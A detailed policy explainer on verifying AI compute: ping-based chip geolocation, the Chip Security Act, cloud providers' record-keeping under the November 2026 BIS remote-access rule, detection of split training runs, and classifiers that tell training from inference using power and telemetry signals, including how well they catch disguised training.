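Suppose the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so the signal covered at most 3,000 km on the round trip, and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. In optical fibre, light travels at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The lower limit holds only if the whole route is fibre, because radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a regulator who wants certainty should use 1,500 km.

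Real delays are longer than these minimums. Cables follow indirect routes, network equipment adds short delays, and the chip takes time to compute the signature. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the upper limit on the chip's distance grows by 300 km. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is. An operator can also add delay on purpose, but cannot make the chip look nearer, because the signal would have to travel faster than light.

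The test can therefore show that a chip is not in China, but it cannot show that a chip is there. Suppose a chip is registered in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China. A reply after 20 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,000 km, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and southern China. The chip may have been smuggled, or the network may just be slow. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald makes the same point, that officials learn the chip is not farther away than its intended buyer.

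The nearer a site is to the border, the closer the landmark has to be. To show that a chip at a site 150 km from China is outside the country, a landmark right beside the site would need to receive a reply within one millisecond. Adding landmarks narrows the possible area, since the chip must lie within the distance limit set by each of them. Even so, the method shows only roughly which region a chip is in, not whether two chips are in the same building. That is good enough for enforcing export controls, but a regulator of training runs also needs to know which chips are wired together, which would require a registry or an inspector.

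This method works only if the secret key stays inside the chip. The landmark measures the distance to whatever device holds the key, so if someone copied the key, a device near the landmark could answer for a chip on another continent. The manufacturer therefore has to store the key where the chip's owner cannot extract it, even with physical access and plenty of time. The regulator also has to trust the landmarks' clocks and the list that matches keys to serial numbers.

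*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early technical study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded that chip designers could probably add such a system in software alone. IAPS estimated in 2024 that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and recommended combining it with a central chip registry. The registry is essential because a ping can confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but not whether it should be there.

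### Comparing the ways to check

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory management tools, and three forms of geolocation (pings, satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to). They judged each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

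To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result depends on assumptions about how well pings resist tampering, and nobody has tested those assumptions against determined smugglers at scale. The advantage of pings grows with the number of chips, because inspectors must travel to each site while a server can query thousands of chips automatically.

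CSET is more cautious overall than IAPS. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It thinks location verification would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling these costs would deter.

A chip that does not respond to a ping may be in China, but it may also be switched off, under repair or on a secure network that blocks outside messages. If 1% of a million legitimate chips were unresponsive at any time, officials would have 10,000 false alarms to sort through. Pings also do not work on chips that lack the necessary software, including those smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

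For these reasons, CSET recommends physical inspections as a supplement, mainly to follow up leads from pings. Inspections can also reveal things that pings cannot, such as how many chips are at a site and how they are connected. Inspectors don't need to check every chip. Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips at a site and 500 of them are missing. An inspector who picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a better than 99% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 100 chips are missing from the site, the chance falls to about 63%.

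Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because operators who know the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the argument does not depend on it, and nuclear inspectors already combine scheduled visits with unannounced ones. Random visits are still slow to uncover problems when there are few inspectors. If inspectors choose a tenth of all sites at random each year, a site with missing chips has a 73% chance of going three years without a visit. Pings would help inspectors decide where to go first.

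The CSET researchers suggest that BIS first let each responsible company choose any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. They also say a single body should know where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and report any that are elsewhere. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. They recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest if it were responsible for exposing its own customers.

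### What Nvidia already requires

Nvidia, a chip designer, runs the system that exists today. On 30 November 2026 it announced a wider compliance programme that will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer compute providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays, so it appears to include a form of the ping method.

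Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Fleet Intelligence is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 22 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025, so the tool probably covers around 1% of the world's stock or less. The new requirement will raise the number of monitored chips, but it leaves out American compute providers and buyers who do not rent out their chips. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products are still there.

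A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for buyers who had already passed screening. He added that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. This suggests that monitoring could work voluntarily, since honest buyers have a reason to accept it when it speeds up their licences.

US authorities have also used a simpler method, hiding tracking devices in some server shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). These devices can help build a criminal case, but each follows a particular shipment, and using them to track millions of chips would be impractical.

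### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks a condition of export. It would cover the high-performance AI chips in two existing export control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, company attestations and ping-based checks. These differ greatly in strength. An attestation is a company's own assurance, so a rule that accepted attestations alone would add little to existing paperwork. The inspection clause calls for "periodic"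 audits, which would allow scheduled visits.

The committee also gave the department more time than the original bill did. The table compares the deadlines Rehman found in the two versions, with the latest possible dates if the Act became law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
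| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The first deadline looks achievable. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents checks chosen because governments and companies could introduce them in about a year. The later deadlines are harder to justify because developers replace their chips every few years. The March version also allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. This may be the bill's most serious weakness, because location checks are of little use without a registry to compare them with.

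The chip industry has mainly objected that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes his account easier to believe and shows that at least some form of location checking is practical.

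Trust is a separate concern. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia has campaigned against backdoors and "kill switches", features that would let an outsider disable a chip. The bill's supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read to require a kill switch. Foreign buyers may still prefer chips that do not report to anyone connected with the US government, and the bill's wording cannot remove that commercial risk.

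Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is infeasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. The first objection doesn't apply to ping-based checks, which only confirm occasionally that a chip is still in the right region. The second is partly right, because a chip in Singapore may be working for a customer anywhere, but officials still need the location to know whose laws apply and which operator to ask.

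The Act is now close to passage. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators released the combined text on 8 December. It was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and then needed final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). The final terms may differ from those of March.

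Even if it passes, the Act will cover only chips that leave the United States. Many of the largest training sites are inside the country, and a regulator would have to rely on other records for those, especially records from compute providers.

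## Using cloud providers as record keepers and gatekeepers

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so a regulator could learn a good deal about frontier training from a handful of compute providers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare these providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. They propose that compute providers take on four roles:

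- **Securing:** protecting model weights and data against theft.
- **Record keeping:** storing information on who used which machines, and for how long.
- **Verifying:** checking a customer's identity and its claims, for example that it trained several small models and not one large one.
- **Enforcing:** limiting or cutting off access for a customer that breaks the rules.

Cloud providers already routinely keep records and close accounts. Their security is good enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues consider it almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Providers can feasibly verify a customer's identity and how much compute the customer used. But without reading the customer's code or data, they can't confirm what a model was trained on, or shut down one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other jobs running.

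Under the proposal, providers would keep most records themselves. They would give information to the government when legally required, for instance under a warrant, after a suspected violation, or when a customer began a very large training run.

### What the records show

Heim and colleagues used interviews and published privacy policies to establish what providers collect.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
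|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, but probably with a loss of performance |
| Server measurements | Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Some do | Yes, but probably with a loss of performance |
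| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

Billing records are the hardest to disguise, and the chip counts and hours in them are enough to set an upper limit on a customer's training compute. For example, a customer that rented 5,000 H100s for 60 days could have crossed the European threshold but not California's.

A customer's cloud bill does not show whether they trained one model or twenty, or ran a chatbot. Measurements of power and network traffic help distinguish these uses, but classifiers that are 95% accurate in research settings may still raise too many false alarms for a regulator.

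### Identifying the customer

Usage records are of little help if the name on the account belongs to a shell company. Because few customers need enough chips to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest examining those few closely, as banks do with high-risk clients. Combining their suggestions gives a procedure like this:

1. The provider confirms the customer's legal identity and finds its beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls it.
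2. The customer declares what it will use the chips for.
3. If the law requires the customer to notify the government of a training run, the provider asks for proof before granting access.
4. The provider compares the declaration with the customer's actual usage and investigates any mismatch.

The US government came close to requiring part of this under Executive Order 14110. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained models above the order's threshold. Critics objected that checking all foreign customers would do little to stop cyberattacks, would intrude on privacy, and would make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues instead favour covering only customers with very large amounts of compute, whether foreign or American.

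The proposal had not become binding when President Trump revoked the order. CNAS (2026) found in June 2026 that cloud providers were still not required to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. Providers probably know who their largest customers are, but CNAS considers this informal knowledge a poor substitute for structured checks and reports.

Export controls have since introduced some duties. In January 2026, the Commerce Department allowed case-by-case sales of H200 chips to China on condition that the recipient use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. In November it applied similar duties much more widely.

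### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, American export law restricted where chips could go but not who could use them over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover the provision of cloud computing, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. Megaspeed, the Singaporean provider with some 50,000 chips unaccounted for, served Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

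The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case.

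A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed explained below. The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between its buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

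The provider also has to identify the customer's ultimate parent company. Suppose a company registered in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. If a holding company in a third country owns it, and a firm in Shenzhen owns the holding company, the rule treats the customer as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, so it still applies if the customer rents through an independent reseller. Data centres and chip exporters therefore have to investigate who owns their customers, a duty very similar to the identity checks that Heim and colleagues proposed.

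The licence requirement continues after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a licence before it starts providing significant computing power to Chinese ones. Data centres that already did so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. This exemption may be hard to police because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models. A customer could rent 10,000 chips for recommendations and then use some of them to train a language model, and a provider that knew only the customer's name and bill would not notice.

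### What 12,000,000 units amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the score stays the same. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) used the same measure to make chips scoring under 21,000, such as the H200, eligible for case-by-case review.

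Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. Together they reach 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at peak in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. The table shows how long a customer at the limit would need for training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| European threshold | 10²⁵ | Just over a year |
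| California's threshold | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |

The rule therefore makes it impractical to train a frontier-scale model on rented chips in a single data centre without a licence. A patient customer could still train a mid-sized model, and many customers could still fine-tune models or distil larger ones.

The limit applies to the speed of computation, whereas the thresholds in European and Californian law apply to the total amount. A customer that rented 7,600 H100s for one week would exceed the limit tenfold, yet at 40% utilisation would perform only 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the European threshold. Limiting speed makes the rule easy to apply, since a provider can tell from the order whether a customer will exceed the limit, but it also means that the rule covers a great deal of ordinary computing, including large inference services.

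The limit is less than half of the about 1,700 H100s that the AI Diffusion Framework allows a buyer in a middle-tier country each year. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives that allowance as 26,900,000 units. A low limit is reasonable if the aim is to restrict China's access to compute, because developers now get much more capability from each operation.

The rule is a narrow way of governing AI development in general, because it depends on where the customer's parent company is, not on what the customer is building. A company based in France could rent 100,000 chips and train a dangerous model without needing a licence under this provision. But the rule does make compute providers gatekeepers, and it will show how well they can identify their customers when the law requires it.

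### Splitting a run between providers

A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from several providers. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation. Five unconnected data centres could each supply 650 without exceeding the limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need at least 43 such data centres, which would be far harder to arrange unnoticed.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that regulators could probably detect developers who split a training run across cloud providers to avoid oversight. The paper calls this practice compute structuring, after the way money launderers break up large payments to avoid reporting rules. A developer can split a run in sequence, by training with one provider and then moving the partly trained model to the next, or in parallel, by training copies on different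 data at several providers and regularly combining the results.

Splitting a run in sequence can hide it from a rule based on total compute, since each provider sees only part of the total. It doesn't help against a limit on speed, because only one provider is working at a time. Splitting a run in parallel gets around a limit on speed, but the data centres have to communicate throughout the run. If they exchanged enough data, BIS might consider them linked.

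Seferis and Fist propose that each provider record the size, timing and network traffic of large jobs and report them under a customer identifier to a central body. That body could then add up each customer's jobs and look for signs that they were connected. Providers already meter data entering and leaving their sites, which would include the transfer of a partly trained model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up at least 800 gigabytes. A transfer of that size would be weak evidence that two jobs were connected, since many customers move that much data for other reasons. It would be more suspicious if one large job ended just before the transfer and another began elsewhere just after it.

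The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the necessary measurements without reading customers' data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share reports with each other or with a central body.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The last assumption matters because the scheme is meant to delay evasion, not to make it impossible. The paper considers a scheme effectively safe if it forces a developer to take three years or more, by which time the frontier will have advanced.

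The assumption about measurements is well supported, but the assumption about the number of providers is weaker. Few companies can host an entire frontier training run, but many more can host a small piece of one, and all of them would have to report. The reporting system mostly does not exist. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate. Providers in one country might share reports voluntarily, although Heim and colleagues note that exchanging customer information could raise antitrust problems.

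Better methods of distributed training could also make parallel splitting harder to detect. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that matched standard training with about 500 times less communication between sites. Those experiments trained models of at most a billion parameters on a few dozen chips, so they don't show that the method works for frontier models. If it does, network traffic will be a much weaker clue, and regulators will depend more on knowing who the customers are.

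### Where the records run out

Some of the largest developers have no outside provider to report on them, so the regulator has to check the company's own declarations. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Meta and SpaceX also run large sites. A company that acts as its own provider has little reason to report on itself, and a provider with a large investment in its customer has a similar conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues propose applying the same duties to providers' internal use of compute and adding outside scrutiny, such as inspections, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for providers.

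Foreign providers are harder to regulate. If one country imposes strict checks, customers can move their work to another. The November rule partly solves this problem because it applies to American chips abroad, and BIS says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule has much less influence over a Chinese cloud provider that uses Huawei's chips.

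The new licence requirement also doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would count remote access as an export. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), if BIS issued controls under the Act, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had licences.

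Enforcement also takes staff and time. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and took part in site checks in Singapore that June. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open, and the Treasury Secretary said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company. Megaspeed was a single provider already under suspicion, whereas the new rule requires BIS to judge ownership and usage at data centres around the world. Heim and colleagues expected that even a domestic scheme would need more government capacity for spot checks.

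BIS also has to enforce a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before.

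### Objections from industry and privacy concerns

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment, though it will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the limit and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. Operators with several sites may have to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier services can be contested, which matters to providers who relied on the position BIS had held since 2009.

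The Carnegie Endowment sets out a broader argument for leaving cloud access open. Renting to Chinese companies lets the US government observe what they are doing, preserves American providers' market share and gives the United States something to withhold later. The argument about leverage is persuasive because cutting off access to a rented chip is easier than recalling an exported one. The argument about visibility is much weaker without a reporting duty. CNAS found that providers don't have to verify their customers or tell the government about them, which would leave the government with little view of what Chinese companies are doing.

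Large providers can also afford identity checks and record keeping more easily than small ones, and Heim and colleagues warn that this could concentrate the market further. Applying these requirements only when providers serve very large customers would reduce the burden, since most small providers could not serve such customers anyway. The November limit of 760 H100s is low enough to affect fairly small providers if they have Chinese customers.

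Privacy concerns are also easier to manage when the rules cover only large customers. European data protection law mainly protects individuals, and a customer that rents thousands of chips is almost always a company. But usage records can reveal trade secrets, such as when a developer is training its next model. Even measurements that exclude a customer's data may expose some details of that data.

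Foreign customers have particular reason to worry about what a government might do with the records. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy. To avoid a similar dispute over compute records, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government of the customer's own country, which would then share some information with the United States. That could work between allies, but China is unlikely to agree, and the November rule is mainly about Chinese companies.

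## Telling training apart from other computing

Billing records don't show whether a customer trained a model or only ran one. Workload classification is the attempt to infer what kind of job a chip is running from signals such as power draw, without reading the job's code or data. A rule that restricts training but not inference depends on being able to tell the two apart.

### Why training leaves a trace

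When a model produces output, the chip performs a forward pass, in which data moves through the network from the first layer to the last. Training starts with the same forward pass, then adds a backward pass and a weight update. The backward pass calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw dips.

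Training repeats the same steps in a regular cycle. When many chips train one model together, they exchange results in each cycle and draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which the cycle lasts about one second and power drops by about 30%. Inference usually has no shared rhythm like this, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

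The pattern of a chip's power draw is more informative than the amount. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running the model on them, but a power meter doesn't show how many tokens the chip processed. Some inference also closely resembles training. Generating a reply depends mainly on memory speed, but reading a long prompt requires heavy arithmetic, as training does. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, compared 286 ways of running models on an H100 without training them. In 101 of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to look at how the signals change over time.

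### Nine signals that chips already report

Every second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already make: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor was, how busy the memory was, how much memory was in use, and how much data the chip sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the chip. Nvidia's profiling software gives more detail, but an earlier monitoring system that relied on it added at least 1,200% to a job's running time.

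The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, scientific simulation and video processing. They divided the recordings into short windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and used them to build a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees.

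With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs outside its training data. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When the researchers built it with data from eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised jobs, whichever model they left out. The variety of GPUs was important, because classifiers built with data from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

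The researchers had disguised 421 of the 867 training runs as other work. They developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training data and measured how often it detected that family. Average detection was 95.2% excluding disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked, and 92.2% including them. Detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families and 42.6% for the hardest to detect.

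Two other results are more encouraging for a regulator. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, and frontier training always needs many chips. It also detected every family of disguise once it had examples to learn from. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favours the defender. That seems right for disguises the defender has seen, but a developer has no reason to reveal a new one. Rahman and Tajdari also acted as both attacker and defender, and they did not test attackers who write their own low-level chip software.

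### How many alarms would be correct

An error rate of 3% sounds low, but most jobs that a regulator screens will be innocent. Suppose providers run the classifier on 10,000 jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and 1 in 100 is in fact undeclared training. The classifier flags 99 of the 100 undeclared training jobs. It also flags 3.06% of the 9,900 honest jobs, which is 303. Only 99 of the 402 alarms are correct, or about one in four:

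Share of alarms that are correct = (0.01 × 0.989) ÷ (0.01 × 0.989 + 0.99 × 0.0306) ≈ 25%

The result depends heavily on how common undeclared training is.

| Undeclared training | Correct alarms per 10,000 jobs | False alarms per 10,000 jobs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 10 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1 job in 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1 job in 1,000 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

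Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct, but most of their runs were training, so a provider screening ordinary customers should not expect a similar rate. Disguise would make the figures worse. If 1 job in 100 were undeclared training, and every such job used the disguise that the classifier detected 42.6% of the time, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

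The example also assumes one decision per job, whereas the published error rates appear to apply to 30-second windows. An hour contains 120 of these. If every flagged window counted as an alarm, an honest customer's job would raise nearly four false alarms an hour on average, so a provider would have to combine many windows into one decision.

An alarm therefore justifies asking a customer questions, but not cutting them off. Inspectors can first discard alarms from jobs too small to matter, such as a job on eight chips. They can also raise the score needed to trigger an alarm, though the classifier would then miss more training. In the 1-in-100 case, if the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% and detection stayed the same, about nine alarms in ten would be correct.

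A second check would help most if its errors had different causes from the first check's. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 91% of the jobs flagged by both checks would be undeclared training, and those jobs would still include almost 98% of all undeclared training. Running the same classifier again is less useful, because an honestly declared job that resembles training will probably still resemble it on the second run.

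### Measuring power from outside the chip

The nine built-in signals reach the classifier through software. A cloud customer normally can't alter them because the provider controls the machine, but a developer that owns its chips could falsify them unless tamper-evident hardware protected the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead used an external probe, clamped around the power cables of one H200, to sample the current about 10 million times a second. A regulator could own such a probe but would need access to the site and a way to stop anyone from interfering with the equipment.

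The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary jobs, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, which suggests cheaper equipment might be enough.

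Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the recordings without having seen examples. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%. The researchers then added a rule based on the brief dip in power during the weight update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They tuned this rule to cause no false alarms on their own ordinary recordings, so it may cause some on new ones. They also compare their results with 98.2%, which they give as Rahman and Tajdari's average on unseen disguises, but that figure is the earlier study's overall accuracy.

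Disguising training reduced its speed by 28 to 69%, so a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. To finish on time, the developer would need up to 3.3 times as many chips, which would make the project easier to notice in other ways. These figures apply only to the four disguises tested, and someone may find one that slows training less.

The accuracy figures may not carry over to other settings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200, made with a different model and measuring set-up. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training flagged 100% of ordinary prompt reading as training. The one trained without those examples flagged only 2.4%, but it completely missed one hidden training run. A regulator would have to test a classifier on each site's normal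 work before relying on it.

### Comparing a chip's activity with its declared work

In Kimpson's method, the verifier records a chip's current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, then flags any later activity that differs from the recording. The verifier therefore doesn't need to predict what hidden training will look like. In a test on one H200, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

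It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time, which makes the low count less impressive. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of declared inference and found no false alarms, but the data are consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour.

An alarm from this system means the chip did something undeclared, which could just as well be a scientific simulation as training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, where inspectors investigate and the operator may have an innocent explanation. Treating alarms as a reason to investigate is a sensible way to use an imperfect detector, provided there are enough inspectors to follow them up.

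The method also depends on an honest and complete reference recording. If the recording leaves out a permitted type of work, the alarm sounds almost constantly while the chip does that work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. If someone has corrupted the recording, the system can miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training. Verifiers would also have to record over several days, since in one trial a short recording from a single day led the system to flag 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. A commercial service that runs many models would need a much larger set of recordings, and Kimpson did not test how the cost would grow.

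### Metering a whole data centre

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large undertaking at a site with 100,000 of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined whether one power meter could monitor an entire facility by tracking the regular cycle of a large training run. They had no measurements from a real facility of this kind, so they simulated the power draw.

In the simulations, a meter taking two readings a second was fast enough. The method detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of windows. By combining weak evidence from many windows over a whole day, however, the method caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. If 1 run in 100 were undeclared training, about nine in ten alarms would be correct, even if all of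 that training used this disguise.

Watching for longer would not catch many of the remaining runs, because for nearly all of them the evidence did not build up over time. However, in a small experiment on real hardware, a model trained with the disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same error. The researchers do not know whether the increase would be as large for frontier models.

A real site would be harder to monitor than the simulated one. Other things can produce the regular cycle that the meter detects, including large batches of inference and the chips' own power management. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw to protect the electricity grid could remove the signal. The method covers only training in which the chips work in step, within a certain range of speeds.

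A compute threshold requires measuring the size of a training run as well as detecting it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computing, though the limit is much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work.

### Testing a machine that nobody trusts

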